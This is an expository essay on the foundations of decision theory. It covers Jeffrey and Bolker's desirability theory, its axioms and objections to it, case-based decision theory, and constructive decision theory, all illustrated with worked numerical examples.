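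Some decision theorists are content to leave this unresolved. To predict what Mr. Smith will choose, one needs only the product of probability and utility for each outcome in each state, however that product is divided between the two. Baccelli accepts this for prediction. But the product doesn't give Mrs. Smith what she wants, which is her husband's opinion, and the position is awkward for a theory meant as a foundation for statistics, where the probabilities themselves matter most.

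Edi Karni and David Schmeidler found a way to separate probability from utility by using another kind of preference. They would have Mr. Smith rank imaginary lotteries over outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded". The lotteries state the chances, so his own opinion of the operation does not affect his ranking. Suppose that, at even chances, he is indifferent between an extra $10 if his wife lives and an extra $20 if she dies. Then a dollar is worth half as much to him if she dies as if she lives. In his real bets, he values a dollar paid on success twice as much as a dollar paid on failure. The difference in utility fully explains this, so he must think success and failure equally likely.

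The method cannot recover a probability for the devastated husband, but it can show that his indifference comes from his utilities. It works for the other husbands, but no one could observe all the preferences it uses. Many of the imaginary lotteries differ in how likely Mrs. Smith is to survive, and nobody can offer her husband a choice between a world in which her chances are 90 per cent and one in which they are 20 per cent. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution needs preferences that extend beyond choices.

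## Jeffrey and Bolker, 1965–1967, replace states with propositions

Savage needed impossible acts because his theory separates states from outcomes and then allows any combination of them. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped that division in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his theory, a person ranks propositions, which are anything that can be true or false, so "it rains", "I take my umbrella" and "I get wet" all belong to the same ranking. According to Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990), Jeffrey originally wanted to handle decisions in which the states depend on the act, and to do so without causal concepts.

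The mathematics came from Ethan Bolker. He had hoped to prove theorems for the logic of quantum mechanics but never came close, as he recalls in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*. He published what he did prove in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and applied it to Jeffrey's theory in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). In *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* (1978), Jeffrey notes that Bolker's theorem came before his own book and made it possible.

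### One ranking for acts, states and outcomes

We can make new propositions from old ones with "not", "and" and "or". A set of propositions that contains everything we can make from its members in this way is a Boolean algebra. It includes a proposition that is true whatever happens, such as "it rains or it doesn't", and a contradiction, such as "it rains and it doesn't". Jeffrey's agent ranks everything in the algebra except the contradiction. She prefers X to Y if she would rather learn that X is true than learn that Y is true. The desirability of X, written des(X), measures how welcome the news would be. A proposition that is true whatever happens is no news, and it is convenient to set its desirability to 0.

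If X and Y cannot both be true, then

des(X or Y) = [P(X)des(X) + P(Y)des(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

The weight on des(X) is P(X) / [P(X) + P(Y)], which is the probability of X given that one of the two is true. Desirability is therefore an expected utility in which the probabilities are conditional on the proposition being evaluated.

This removes the difficulty about moral hazard. Suppose the woman who is considering health insurance thinks she will fall ill with probability 0.3 if she buys it, because she will take less care, and 0.2 if she does not. Being insured has a desirability of −2 for her if she is ill and 4 if she is well. Being uninsured has a desirability of −20 if she is ill and 6 if she is well. Then

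des(buy) = 0.3 × (−2) + 0.7 × 4 = 2.2
des(don't buy) = 0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × 6 = 0.8.

She should buy the insurance, and she did not need to find states that are independent of her choice.

She can also describe her situation in more or less detail without changing the answer. If she divides "insured and ill" into a short illness (probability 0.2, desirability 1) and a long one (0.1, −8), she gets 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) + 0.7 × 4, which is still 2.2. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls this partition invariance and thinks every reasonable theory of choice must have it, because people make decisions in small worlds. Savage's formula is certain to be right only in the grand world.

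Jeffrey's theory also removes Mr. Smith's problem with impossible acts. "I receive $50 and my wife is alive" is a proposition, and he can say how welcome it would be. He doesn't have to say how much he would like it in a state in which she is dead, because that combination is a contradiction and has no place in the ranking. More generally, a theory built on gambles may ask a person to imagine that a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather, while Jeffrey's theory lets her keep her actual beliefs about what causes what. Broome (1990) says in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* that Jeffrey considered this the theory's main advantage.

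In *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, Mongin and Baccelli (2020) agree that Savage's definitions fit common sense badly, but they think a solution would have to keep states, acts and outcomes distinct. They object that blurring the differences does not show how to formalize them. Bolker conceded that the theory blurs an "often useful distinction". The objection is fair if the aim is to model the structure of a decision, but it has less force if the aim is to say what a person believes and wants, since people have beliefs and wishes about states, acts and outcomes alike.

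### Propositions without complete worlds

Broome points out that the value of an outcome such as Savage's swim with friends depends on what might follow. A swimmer might get cramp, so how much a person wants the swim depends partly on how likely she thinks cramp is. The value she gives to swimming and getting cramp depends in turn on how likely she thinks she would be to drown. In practice people stop somewhere and treat the result as an outcome, but Broome objects that they can't do so in principle, because it is never certain what good or harm will come of anything.

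Bolker's theorem includes this idea by assuming that the algebra is atomless. This means that for every proposition in the algebra other than the contradiction, the algebra also contains a more specific one that is not a contradiction. "I swim" can be narrowed to "I swim and get cramp", then to "I swim, get cramp and drown", and so on without end. An atomless algebra therefore cannot contain a complete possible world, because that would be a proposition that settles every question and so could not be made more specific.

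One can picture propositions as regions of a line from 0 to 1, with the length of each region as its probability. Two regions are the same proposition if they differ only by a set of length zero, so a single point counts as the contradiction. Any region with positive length can be cut into two smaller ones that also have positive length. Mongin and Baccelli note that every algebra to which Bolker's theorem applies has essentially this structure.

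Jeffrey (1978) describes a model of his theory that still uses a set of points, with a probability measure and a utility function u on them. The desirability of a region is the average of u over it. If probability is uniform from 0 to 1 and u(x) = x, the region from 0.2 to 0.6 has a desirability of 0.4. Changing u to a million at the single point 0.5 doesn't change any region's average or any preference, because that point has probability zero. Nothing in the agent's preferences corresponds to the utility of any single point, though a theorist may think of the points as worlds and give each a utility.

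Jeffrey's theory can therefore serve as an agent-first foundation that starts from thinkable propositions. It shows that one can derive expected utility without complete worlds, but it does not prove that they are unsuitable as outcomes. Broome himself calls them plausible candidates, because the value of a complete world does not depend on what might follow.

### What each axiom does

Bolker assumes that the algebra is atomless and complete. Completeness means that it contains the disjunction ("A or B or C or …") of any set of incompatible propositions in it, even an infinite set. Atomlessness, together with the other axioms, ensures that for any proposition and any fraction, there is a more specific proposition with exactly that fraction of its probability and the same desirability. The theory uses these more specific propositions for measurement. For example, one can divide "it rains"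 into two halves that are equally likely and equally unwelcome. Savage did roughly the same thing by dividing states with coin tosses.

The remaining axioms are about preference. The ranking must be complete and transitive, as in the earlier theories. It must also be continuous, which excludes sudden jumps. If a series of ever broader (or ever narrower) propositions has A as its limit, and the person ranks A strictly between B and C, then from some point in the series onwards she must also rank every proposition between B and C.

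The averaging axiom concerns two incompatible propositions, A and B. If an agent prefers A to B, she must rank "A or B" strictly between them, and if she is indifferent between them, she must rank "A or B" equally with both. A diplomat who would rather go to Lisbon than to Oslo should find the news "Lisbon or Oslo" worse than "Lisbon" and better than "Oslo". Broome thinks this axiom is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which covers mixtures with any probabilities. In the averaging axiom, the probabilities of A and B themselves determine the mixture.

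The averaging axiom requires everything in the ranking to have a positive probability. If Oslo had probability 0, "Lisbon or Oslo" would be exactly as good as Lisbon, which the axiom forbids. Bolker defended this requirement by saying that a person can leave out whatever she thinks has no chance of being true. Mongin and Baccelli object that propositions with probability 0 matter in decisions that unfold over time and in game theory, where a player may need to consider what she would do after a move she is certain her opponent won't make. I think the objection is right about games, because a theory that leaves out the move can't represent what she would do after it.

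Impartiality is the least transparent of the axioms. Suppose the diplomat would be equally happy with Lisbon or Madrid, each with a desirability of 10, and that Oslo has a desirability of 0. The probabilities are 0.2 for Lisbon, 0.1 for Madrid and 0.2 for Oslo. Then "Lisbon or Oslo" has a desirability of 2 / 0.4 = 5, and "Madrid or Oslo" has a desirability of 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. She prefers the first, so she must think Lisbon more likely than Madrid. If she were indifferent between the two, she would have to think Lisbon and Madrid equally likely. Impartiality requires this test for equal probability to have the same result whichever third posting replaces Oslo.

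Broome finds it unsatisfactory that this explanation already relies on the expected-utility formula that the axiom is supposed to help derive. He adds that Savage's P4, which requires the choice between two bets to be the same whatever the prize, has the same problem. In the slides for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, *The Logic of Decision* (1998), Bolker compared impartiality to Euclid's parallel postulate and, more bluntly than Broome, called it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles".

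Bolker's later account of the proof explains what the axiom adds. For any number x and proposition A, let

J(x, A) = x × P(A) − P(A)des(A) = P(A) × [x − des(A)].

For a fixed x, the values of J add up over incompatible propositions. For a fixed A, J rises with x and equals zero only when x = des(A). Bolker proved that averaging and continuity guarantee that a function with these two properties exists, and hence that every proposition has a desirability. Averaging and continuity alone do not guarantee that the function has the form above, in which P(A) is the same for every x, but adding impartiality does.

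The theorem is that, if all the axioms hold, there are a probability function P and a desirability function des for which the formula for "X or Y" always holds and the person prefers A to B exactly when des(A) is greater than des(B).

### The same preferences with different beliefs

The theorem does not give a unique P. Suppose the woman with the umbrella gives rain a probability of 0.25 and a desirability (des) of −6, and no rain a probability of 0.75 and a desirability of 2. Whatever the weather, she thinks she is equally likely to take the umbrella or leave it. We get another P that fits her preferences if we multiply the probability of each proposition by 1 + 0.1 × des and divide its desirability by the same factor.

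| Proposition | P | des | New P | New des |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.25 | −6 | 0.10 | −15 |
| No rain | 0.75 | 2 | 0.90 | 1.67 |
| Rain, takes umbrella | 0.125 | −4 | 0.075 | −6.67 |
| Rain, leaves umbrella | 0.125 | −8 | 0.025 | −40 |
| No rain, takes umbrella | 0.375 | 1 | 0.4125 | 0.91 |
| No rain, leaves umbrella | 0.375 | 3 | 0.4875 | 2.31 |
| Takes umbrella | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.4875 | −0.26 |
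| Leaves umbrella | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5125 | 0.24 |

The new probabilities still add up correctly, and the new desirabilities put the eight propositions, and every other proposition in the algebra, in the same order as the old ones. It is therefore impossible to tell from her preferences whether she thinks the chance of rain is 25 per cent or 10 per cent, or even whether she thinks rain is equally likely with or without her umbrella. On the old numbers, the probability of rain is 0.25 whether she takes it or not, while on the new ones it is about 0.15 if she takes it and 0.05 if she leaves it.

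In general, if the proposition that is true whatever happens has a desirability of 0, one may replace P and des with

P′(A) = P(A) × [1 + c × des(A)]
des′(A) = a × des(A) / [1 + c × des(A)]

for any positive a and any c that keeps 1 + c × des(A) above zero for every A in the ranking. The constant a only changes the unit, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. The constant c is new. If nothing the woman can describe is worse than −8 or better than 3, then c can be anything between −1/3 and 1/8, and her probability of rain can be anything between 0.0625 and 0.75.

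Some of her probabilities cannot change. If she does not care how a coin lands, for example, "heads" has a desirability of 0, so the factor is 1. Savage would measure her belief in rain by asking whether she would rather bet on rain or on heads for the same prize. Jeffrey does not assume that she can rank such bets, and he and Bolker both attribute the looser result to having fewer preferences to work from.

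The looseness causes trouble when recovering Savage's theory as a special case. Bradley does this by treating an act as a set of conditionals ("if it rains, I get wet; if not, I stay dry") and multiplying the desirability of each state and outcome together by the probability of the state alone. Mongin and Baccelli object that the result depends on which P and des one picks. On the old numbers, taking the umbrella is worth 0.25 × (−4) + 0.75 × 1 = −0.25 and leaving it is worth 0.25, so she should leave it. On the new numbers, taking it is worth about 0.15 and leaving it about −1.92, so she should take it. Jeffrey's own formula avoids this reversal because it multiplies each desirability by the probability of the same proposition, and the factors cancel.

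One remedy is to assume that desirability has no upper or lower limit. Then every c other than 0 makes some probability negative, so P is unique. Savage's theory cannot allow unlimited utilities, because one could use them to build a St. Petersburg gamble with infinite utility, but Jeffrey's agent doesn't have to rank that gamble. Still, Joyce thinks rational preferences should never be unbounded, and Mongin and Baccelli call the assumption artificial. Broome objects that nobody has said clearly what is special about the preferences of someone whose desirabilities have no limits.

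Joyce prefers to take comparative belief as basic alongside preference. The woman also ranks propositions by how confident she is in them, and this second ranking satisfies its own axioms. For example, if she is more confident in X than in Y, she must also be more confident in "X or Z" than in "Y or Z", where Z is incompatible with both. In 1964 the mathematician Villegas proved that such a ranking fixes a unique probability function if it is continuous and the propositions can be divided endlessly. If she is exactly as confident of rain as of two heads in two tosses, her probability of rain is 0.25 and c must be 0.

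The drawback is that belief can no longer be derived from preference alone, which Mongin and Baccelli describe as a departure from the main tradition of decision theory. Joyce readily accepts this. He argues that if preferences settled everything a person believes, someone with moderate desires would be unable to hold certain opinions about what is likely, merely because she did not feel strongly enough. A Buddhist who had extinguished all desire could still think some events improbable. Joyce's argument is good, and Savage's followers can't fairly object to the drawback, since they also need something beyond choices to find out what Mr. Smith believes.

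Broome also found that a well-known result about society's preferences can fail in Jeffrey's theory. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if everyone's preferences and society's preferences obey expected utility theory, and society prefers whatever everyone prefers, then society's utility is the sum of individual utilities. Broome could prove this in Jeffrey's theory only by assuming that everyone's desirabilities are unbounded and that, for anything one person likes or dislikes, there is something she finds equally good or bad that leaves everyone else indifferent. Most people rank nuclear war near the bottom, for example, so there would have to be a prospect that one person finds just as bad and nobody else minds. Broome suspects that Harsanyi's result may hold in other theories only because they require preferences over gambles that are causally impossible.

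### Endlessly divisible propositions

Bolker's algebra contains infinitely many propositions, more than anyone can entertain. Savage's P6 also requires infinitely many states, but Mongin and Baccelli point out that Savage's followers have alternatives. Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, for example, derived a similar result in 1963 with finitely many states. Versions of Bolker's theorem for finite algebras prove that suitable pairs of probabilities and desirabilities exist, but they don't establish how many different pairs are suitable.

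A defender can reply that a person's thoughts need not be infinitely detailed as long as her preferences could be extended to an atomless algebra without breaking the axioms. Joyce suggests reading the axioms for comparative belief as conditions of "coherent extendibility" in this sense. An extension might begin by refining "it rains" to "it rains and the next toss is heads", then to "it rains and the next two tosses are heads", and so on.

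This makes the theory much more believable as a standard for human beings, but somewhat less precise. A person with a few dozen opinions could extend them in many ways, and different extensions may give her different probabilities. It also complicates the idea that the theory starts from what an agent can think, because a real person can think about only a small part of the propositions that Bolker's theorem uses. Atomlessness removes complete worlds, which are too detailed for anyone to entertain, but the completeness of the algebra adds infinite disjunctions, which are no easier to entertain.

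### Probabilities for one's own acts

"I take my umbrella" is a proposition like any other, so Jeffrey's agent assigns a probability to it. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay that supports the framework, also includes propositions about the agent's own future beliefs. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn objected that someone who is still deciding what to do cannot assign probabilities to her options.

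Part of their case is about betting. Suppose that leaving the umbrella at home is worth £3 more to a woman than taking it, and someone offers her a ticket that pays £10 if she takes it. If the ticket costs £6, she can buy it, take the umbrella and end up £1 better off than if she had refused the ticket and left the umbrella. If it costs £8, she would end up £1 worse off. She will therefore pay up to £7 however likely she previously thought she was to take the umbrella, so the price reflects the £3 she would give up by taking it and doesn't measure that probability.

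The example shows that bets cannot measure such beliefs, but she may still have them. Mr. Smith's bets on his wife's operation were misleading too, yet he had an opinion about it. Jeffrey's theory also does not rely on bets of this kind. In the table above, taking the umbrella has a desirability of −0.25 and leaving it 0.25. The news that she will do one or the other has a desirability of 0, halfway between the two, as it should if she thinks them equally likely.

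Another of Levi's arguments is harder to answer. A woman who knows that she is rational, and has worked out that leaving the umbrella is best, can be certain that she will leave it. Taking it then has probability 0, and Jeffrey's theory cannot give it a desirability, because the formula would divide by zero. She could no longer say that taking it would have been worse. One can reply that people who are still deliberating have not yet worked out what is best, and that even afterwards they may be absent-minded or weak-willed. This is true of people, but it is odd for a theory of rationality to depend on these facts.

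To calculate the desirability of taking the umbrella, the woman needs only the probability of rain given that she takes it. How likely she is to take it makes no difference. But Bolker's theorem needs the probability of the act itself, because its algebra contains "it rains and I take the umbrella" and "it doesn't rain and I take the umbrella", and the probabilities of these two add up to the probability of taking it. Deleting acts from the algebra would delete the propositions she wants to evaluate. Someone who accepts Levi's argument would do better to take conditional probabilities as basic. Joyce (1999) proved a theorem in Bolker's style that starts from belief and preference under a supposition, such as that she takes the umbrella.

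### News and causes

Jeffrey's theory measures how welcome the news of an act would be, and an act can be good news without doing any good. Broome illustrates this with a case from the philosopher David Lewis. You and your twin must each act nicely or nastily, without communicating, and each of you cares only about your own payoff. If both of you are nice, you get 5, and if both are nasty, you get 1. If you alone are nasty, you get 7, and if you alone are nice, you get 0. You think so much alike that, whatever you do, your twin will do the same with a probability of, say, 0.9. Then

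des(nice) = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5
des(nasty) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6.

Jeffrey's theory favours being nice. But your choice has no effect on your twin's, and whichever she makes, you do better by being nasty. Most decision theorists conclude that you should be nasty, and that Jeffrey confused evidence with causation. Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Broome thinks such cases are common, because people deciding whether to join a union, for instance, may be similar enough that each person's choice is evidence of what the others will do.

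Jeffrey responded in the book's second edition with a requirement he called ratifiability. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best on the supposition that you have finally decided on it. If you suppose that you have decided to be nice, you can be fairly sure that your twin has too, and actually being nasty would then get you 7 instead of 5. So the decision to be nice is not ratifiable, but the decision to be nasty is. This gives the causal theorists' answer without mentioning causes, but only if your action gives no evidence about your twin beyond what your final decision already gives.

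Broome himself defends the theory by treating it as an account of value and leaving decisions to another theory. If you learned that you were going to be nice, you would be right to be pleased, since your twin would probably be nice as well. In that sense it would be better for you to be nice, even if you ought to be nasty. Savage's theory cannot express this judgment. The defence is convincing, but it gives up a good deal for something introduced as a theory of decision, because a person who knows how welcome each piece of news would be still needs a rule for choosing.

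Joyce accepts that consequence. He thinks Jeffrey's theory fails as a logic of decision, but he argues that causal decision theory needs it. A causal theorist who advises the woman with the umbrella must assign a value to "it rains and I leave it at home". That proposition leaves open whether she catches a cold or borrows a colleague's umbrella, so its value must be an average over these possibilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each would be, and Jeffrey's formula gives that average.

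## Theories that start from past cases or build their own states, 1995–2024

Savage's agent must know which states are possible, and Jeffrey's must rank a whole algebra of propositions, so both need opinions about things that have never come up. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a much less demanding theory in *Case-Based Decision Theory* (1995) and developed it at length in their 2001 book, *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*. In this theory, a person remembers particular problems, what someone did about each and how it turned out, and she prefers acts that went well in problems similar to the one she faces now.

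Gilboa and Schmeidler accept Savage's use of states in the omelette problem, because the problem itself supplies them: "the egg is good" and "the egg is rotten". Their example of a problem without ready-made states is a couple hiring a nanny. A candidate might be careless or dishonest, or might be excellent and leave after a month, and a state would have to specify how every candidate would perform in every respect. With three candidates and only four ways each could turn out, there are 4³ = 64 states. Savage would have the couple rank every function from these states to the four outcomes. There are 4⁶⁴ such acts, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, but the couple can perform only three, and in practice couples choose by asking for references.

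### Adding up references

A case is a triple (q, a, r), where q is a past problem, a is the act someone chose and r is the result. The person's memory is the set of cases she knows about, including other people's. She also has a utility u(r) for each result and a similarity s(p, q), from 0 to 1, between her present problem p and each past problem q. The score of an act is

U(a) = the sum of s(p, q) × u(r) over all remembered cases in which someone chose a.

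Suppose candidate A has two references and candidate B has one.

| | Similarity of the earlier job | Utility of the result |
|---|---|---|
| A, first reference | 0.9 | 6 |
| A, second reference | 0.5 | 2 |
| B, only reference | 0.6 | 8 |

Then U(A) = 0.9 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.4 and U(B) = 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, so the couple should hire A. They could instead divide each total by the sum of its similarity weights, which gives a weighted average. A's average is 6.4 / 1.4, or about 4.6, and B's is 4.8 / 0.6, or 8, so by this rule they should hire B.

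Gilboa and Schmeidler discuss both rules. The weights in the average add up to 1 and behave like probabilities estimated from past frequencies, so averaging suits someone who has faced nearly the same problem many times. It works badly for someone who remembers only cases very different from the current one. If B's earlier job had a similarity of 0.01 to this one, B's average would still be 8, but it would drop to 0 if the similarity were exactly 0.

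Unlike in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the choice here depends on where the zero of the utility scale is set. Subtracting 4 from each utility gives A a score of 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0.8 and B a score of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so the couple switch to B. Gilboa and Schmeidler interpret the zero as an aspiration level, the result a person regards as just good enough. In this example, the couple choose A if the level is below 2 on the original scale and B if it is above 2.

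### Habit and untried acts

Suppose a man has eaten lunch ten times at one café, with a utility of 1 each time, and twice at another, with a utility of 4 each time. If all these lunches are equally similar to today's, summing the utilities gives scores of 10 and 8, so he returns to the first café out of something like habit. Averaging them gives 1 and 4, so he goes to the second. Under either rule, he won't try a third café he has never visited, because an act with no remembered cases scores zero and he already has a better option. This is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough.

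A higher aspiration level changes his behaviour. If he comes to expect 2 from a lunch, the first café's sum falls to −10 and the second's to 4. If he expects 5, both sums are negative and he tries somewhere new. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that, when the same problem keeps recurring and the aspiration level adjusts to experience in a suitable way, the sum rule eventually leads to the act with the highest expected payoff, while the average rule does not. If every option disappoints, each further visit to a café lowers its score under the sum rule, so the man eventually goes back to places he had given up on. Under the average rule, he may never return to a good café that served him one bad lunch.

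Giving every untried act the same score is plainly wrong for many choices. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, point out that it would make a woman as likely to buy a house in a neighbourhood she doesn't know as one in a neighbourhood where she used to live happily. They therefore define similarity between pairs of a problem and an act, so that buying the earlier house counts as evidence about buying this one. The 2001 book goes further and compares whole cases. Someone who has used only drinks machines expects a sandwich machine to give him a sandwich, although no machine has ever given him one. These changes make the theory more believable, but they take it some way from its starting point, because the man at the machine has to know how much he would like a result that is not in his memory.

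### Whether similarity is easier to judge than probability

The couple's choice depends heavily on the figures 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6. If B's earlier job had a similarity of 0.9, B would score 7.2 and win under either rule. An obvious objection is that similarity now plays the role that probability played for Savage, and that the theory explains where similarities come from no better than Savage explained where a person gets her probabilities.

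Gilboa and Schmeidler answer that probability depends on similarity anyway. A patient who asks for the success rate of an operation wants the rate among patients like her, not among everyone who ever had it, and if she defines "like her" too narrowly, no patients will qualify. Even someone who gives the six faces of a die equal probabilities relies on the faces being alike. These examples show that people who estimate probabilities have to judge similarity, but not that they can put a number on it.

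Their other answer is about practice. In the 1990s, President Clinton had to decide whether to intervene militarily in Bosnia. He might have agreed with all of Savage's axioms and still had no idea how to assign probabilities to a vast set of states. He could certainly think about earlier wars, but supporters of intervention cited the Gulf War, opponents cited Vietnam, and much of their disagreement was over which of the two Bosnia resembled.

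In simpler settings, evidence can constrain the similarity function. Kurtz, a psychologist, and a colleague in economics wrote a program that calculates what a case-based agent would do, and ran it on a standard set of problems in which people learn to classify objects. In their model, similarity fell as the distance between the objects' descriptions grew. The program correctly predicted which problems people find harder and how fast they learn. This supports the theory as an account of how people learn such tasks. However, the experimenters had a list of features with which to measure distance, and there is no agreed list for wars.

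### Translating cases into states

One can also rewrite an expected-utility problem as a case-based one. In the umbrella example, rain had a probability of 0.2. Suppose the woman has four imaginary memories, one for each cell of her table, such as leaving the umbrella at home in rain with a utility of 0. If her present problem has a similarity of 0.2 to the rainy cases and 0.8 to the dry ones, each act's score equals its expected utility. Conversely, Gilboa and Schmeidler think that a large enough set of states, with suitable probabilities, could probably reproduce any case-based choices. They add that Akihiko Matsui proved a formal equivalence in 2000 that needs no imaginary cases.

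They accept that observed choices are therefore unlikely to decide between the theories. They see the two as languages for writing more specific theories, and ask which is more convenient for a given problem. That is reasonable for an economist who wants to predict behaviour, but how the translation works matters more for the choice of foundation. The woman's four "memories" are of things that never happened, and someone had to draw up Savage's table before giving them to her. A theory that uses such memories has the mathematics of case-based theory but no longer starts from experience.

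Case-based decision theory and expected utility theory differ over what a remembered event is evidence for. In the basic case-based rule, a case affects only the score of the act chosen in it. In expected utility theory, it changes the probabilities of states and so may affect every act. Gilboa and Schmeidler describe a woman who drives to the airport by road A, arrives on time, and hears on the way that road B is closed. She should obviously take road A again next week, however high her aspirations, because she knows she would have been late on road B. The basic rule does not capture this reasoning unless she adds a hypothetical case in which she took road B and arrived late. Gilboa and Schmeidler concede that both theories are extreme in this respect, since the basic rule gives no weight to what would have happened and expected utility theory gives it as much weight as what did happen.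 *Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty* (Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson 2020) combines the two approaches in a model of an agent who gives weight both to general theories of what generates her observations and to similar past cases.

### Utilities for remembered results

The early axioms for case-based decisions assumed that results were already amounts of utility, so critics could fairly say that the theory had replaced probability but taken utility for granted. In *Utility in Case-Based Decision Theory*, Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002) derived utility and similarity together from preferences, as Savage had derived utility and probability.

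Suppose that the couple remember two earlier jobs. A better result in the first would favour candidate A, and a better result in the second would favour candidate B. As things stand, they are indifferent between the two. They would also be indifferent if the first job had gone well instead of fairly and the second had gone tolerably instead of badly, so these two improvements cancel out. Now adjust the results of other remembered jobs until the couple are indifferent when the first job went well and the second badly. If changing "well" to "superbly" in the first job is again cancelled by changing "badly" to "tolerably" in the second, then

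u(well) − u(fairly) = u(superbly) − u(well).

Ramsey made the same comparison of gaps using an ethically neutral proposition, but here it works without probabilities. The scale's zero is fixed at a result that counts neither for nor against an act, so only the unit is arbitrary.

The method depends on preferences the couple would have had if their memories had been different. A second version of the proof uses only results they have actually experienced, but they must imagine each case occurring any number of times. Under its main axiom, if two sets of cases each favour A over B, the combined set must also favour A over B. The 2001 book defends a similar axiom with the example of a patient who, when two doctors at different hospitals both recommend treatment A, would see little point in making them pool their records.

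The average rule violates this axiom. Suppose that at one hospital treatment A succeeded in its only trial and B in 8 of 9, while at another A succeeded in 1 of 9 trials and B failed in its only one. A has the higher success rate at each hospital, but in the pooled records A succeeded in 2 of 10 trials and B in 8 of 10. The sum rule satisfies the axiom, but at the first hospital it ranks B above A mainly because doctors there have used B more often. Another axiom requires that enough repetitions of one set of cases can outweigh any other set. Gilboa and colleagues note that this excludes a voter who would never forgive a politician's embezzlement, however many good deeds the politician had done.

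Gilboa and Schmeidler base their theory on actual experience but use imaginary memories to measure a person's similarities and utilities. They argue that only an outside observer needs this measurement, because a person who knows her own tastes can apply the formula to what she remembers. They are right, and the theory has a real advantage in use, because she needs utilities only for results that have occurred. However, its utilities and similarities are no easier to observe than Savage's utilities and probabilities, because nobody can observe what she would choose if she remembered the Vietnam War happening five times.

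### States built from tests

Other theorists kept expected utility but stopped treating the states as given. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2018) starts with a few simple choices, such as buying shares or leaving money in the bank, and a few true-or-false statements about the world, called tests, such as "the economy will be strong next year". An act is a short program of the form "if the economy is strong, buy shares; otherwise, leave the money in the bank", and programs can contain other programs. The person ranks these programs as pieces of text, and the theorist derives everything else, including the states, from that ranking.

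With n tests there are 2ⁿ ways to answer all of them, and if her preferences are complete, these combinations of answers can serve as her states. A person who takes some statements as obvious can exclude the combinations that contradict them. The main axiom is cancellation. Take two lists of programs of equal length that, whatever the answers to the tests, lead to the same simple choices overall, though perhaps in a different order. She may not regard every program in the first list as at least as good as its counterpart in the second and one of them as better. One such pair of lists is:

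- "shares if strong, otherwise bank" and "bank if strong, otherwise shares";
- "shares" and "bank".

Whether or not the economy is strong, each list contains shares once and the bank once. If she likes the first program in the upper list at least as much as "shares", she must like "bank" at least as much as the second program in the upper list. Cancellation makes preferences transitive and implies a version of Savage's sure-thing principle.

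Blume and colleagues prove that an agent's complete preferences over programs satisfy the cancellation axiom exactly when the agent can be represented as ranking programs by expected utility, using some set of states, set of outcomes, probability function and utility function. Incomplete preferences require a stronger version of the axiom, several probability or utility functions, and usually more states.

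The theorem does not provide a unique probability. Suppose she ranks "shares" first, then "shares if strong, otherwise bank", then "bank if strong, otherwise shares", and "bank" last. If shares and the bank each have a single outcome, any probability of a strong economy above ½ fits her ranking. But the theorist may also treat shares in a strong economy and shares in a weak one as different outcomes. If shares are then worth 10 more than the bank in a strong economy and 1 more in a weak one, a probability of 0.2 also fits, because 0.2 × 10 is greater than 0.8 × 1. Mr. Smith's bets raised the same problem. Blume and colleagues acknowledge that expected utility does not come "for free" here, since talk of beliefs and desires makes sense only if something outside the theory justifies the choice of outcomes.

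Because the tests are sentences, two descriptions of the same fact can affect a person differently. In a 1982 study by McNeil and colleagues, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Radiation was preferred by 18 per cent when the figures gave the number of patients still alive at each stage, and by 44 per cent when they gave the number who had died. In Savage's theory "90 of 100 survive" and "10 of 100 die" are one event, so the theory cannot represent the difference. Blume and colleagues can treat them as separate tests for anyone who hasn't connected them. This describes the mistake well, but it also lets a theorist excuse many inconsistencies by supposing that the person has overlooked a connection.

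The constructed states can also differ in ways she can't express. Suppose the outcomes are fixed sums of money, there are no tests, and she prefers $50,000 to buying Google shares and buying the shares to getting nothing. With only one state, the shares would have to yield either $50,000 or nothing for certain, and she would be indifferent between the shares and whichever it was. To explain her ranking, the theorist therefore needs two states, one in which Google is a good investment and one in which it is bad, although her language has no sentence that distinguishes them.

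### Tastes, effects and new possibilities

Another way to derive states is from choices between menus. Suppose a woman is booking a table for next week, and prefers a restaurant that serves fish and steak to one that serves only fish and to one that serves only steak. She will eat only one dish, so she must think she might want either. The economist David Kreps, and in 2001 Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, used such preferences to model people who cannot list everything that might happen. Each derived state is a possible future ranking of the items on the menu, as Blume and colleagues explain, so the woman need not know what would make her want steak.

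In 2006 Edi Karni dropped states altogether. His agent chooses an action, such as fitting a smoke alarm, together with a bet on its effects, such as fire insurance. The theory yields action-dependent probabilities for the effects, and utilities for combinations of money and effect. For the woman who was considering health insurance, it can therefore assign a probability to her falling ill if she buys it, which was not possible with Savage's states.

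A list of states may also prove too short, whoever draws it up. Gilboa and Schmeidler remark that an expected-utility agent learns by ruling possibilities out, whereas a case-based agent learns by finding out what can happen. In 2013, Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø extended expected utility to cover the discovery of new possibilities. They build states as in the nanny example. If the couple think of a fifth way a nanny could turn out, the 64 states become 5³ = 125. If they hear of a fourth candidate instead, each of the 64 states splits into four.

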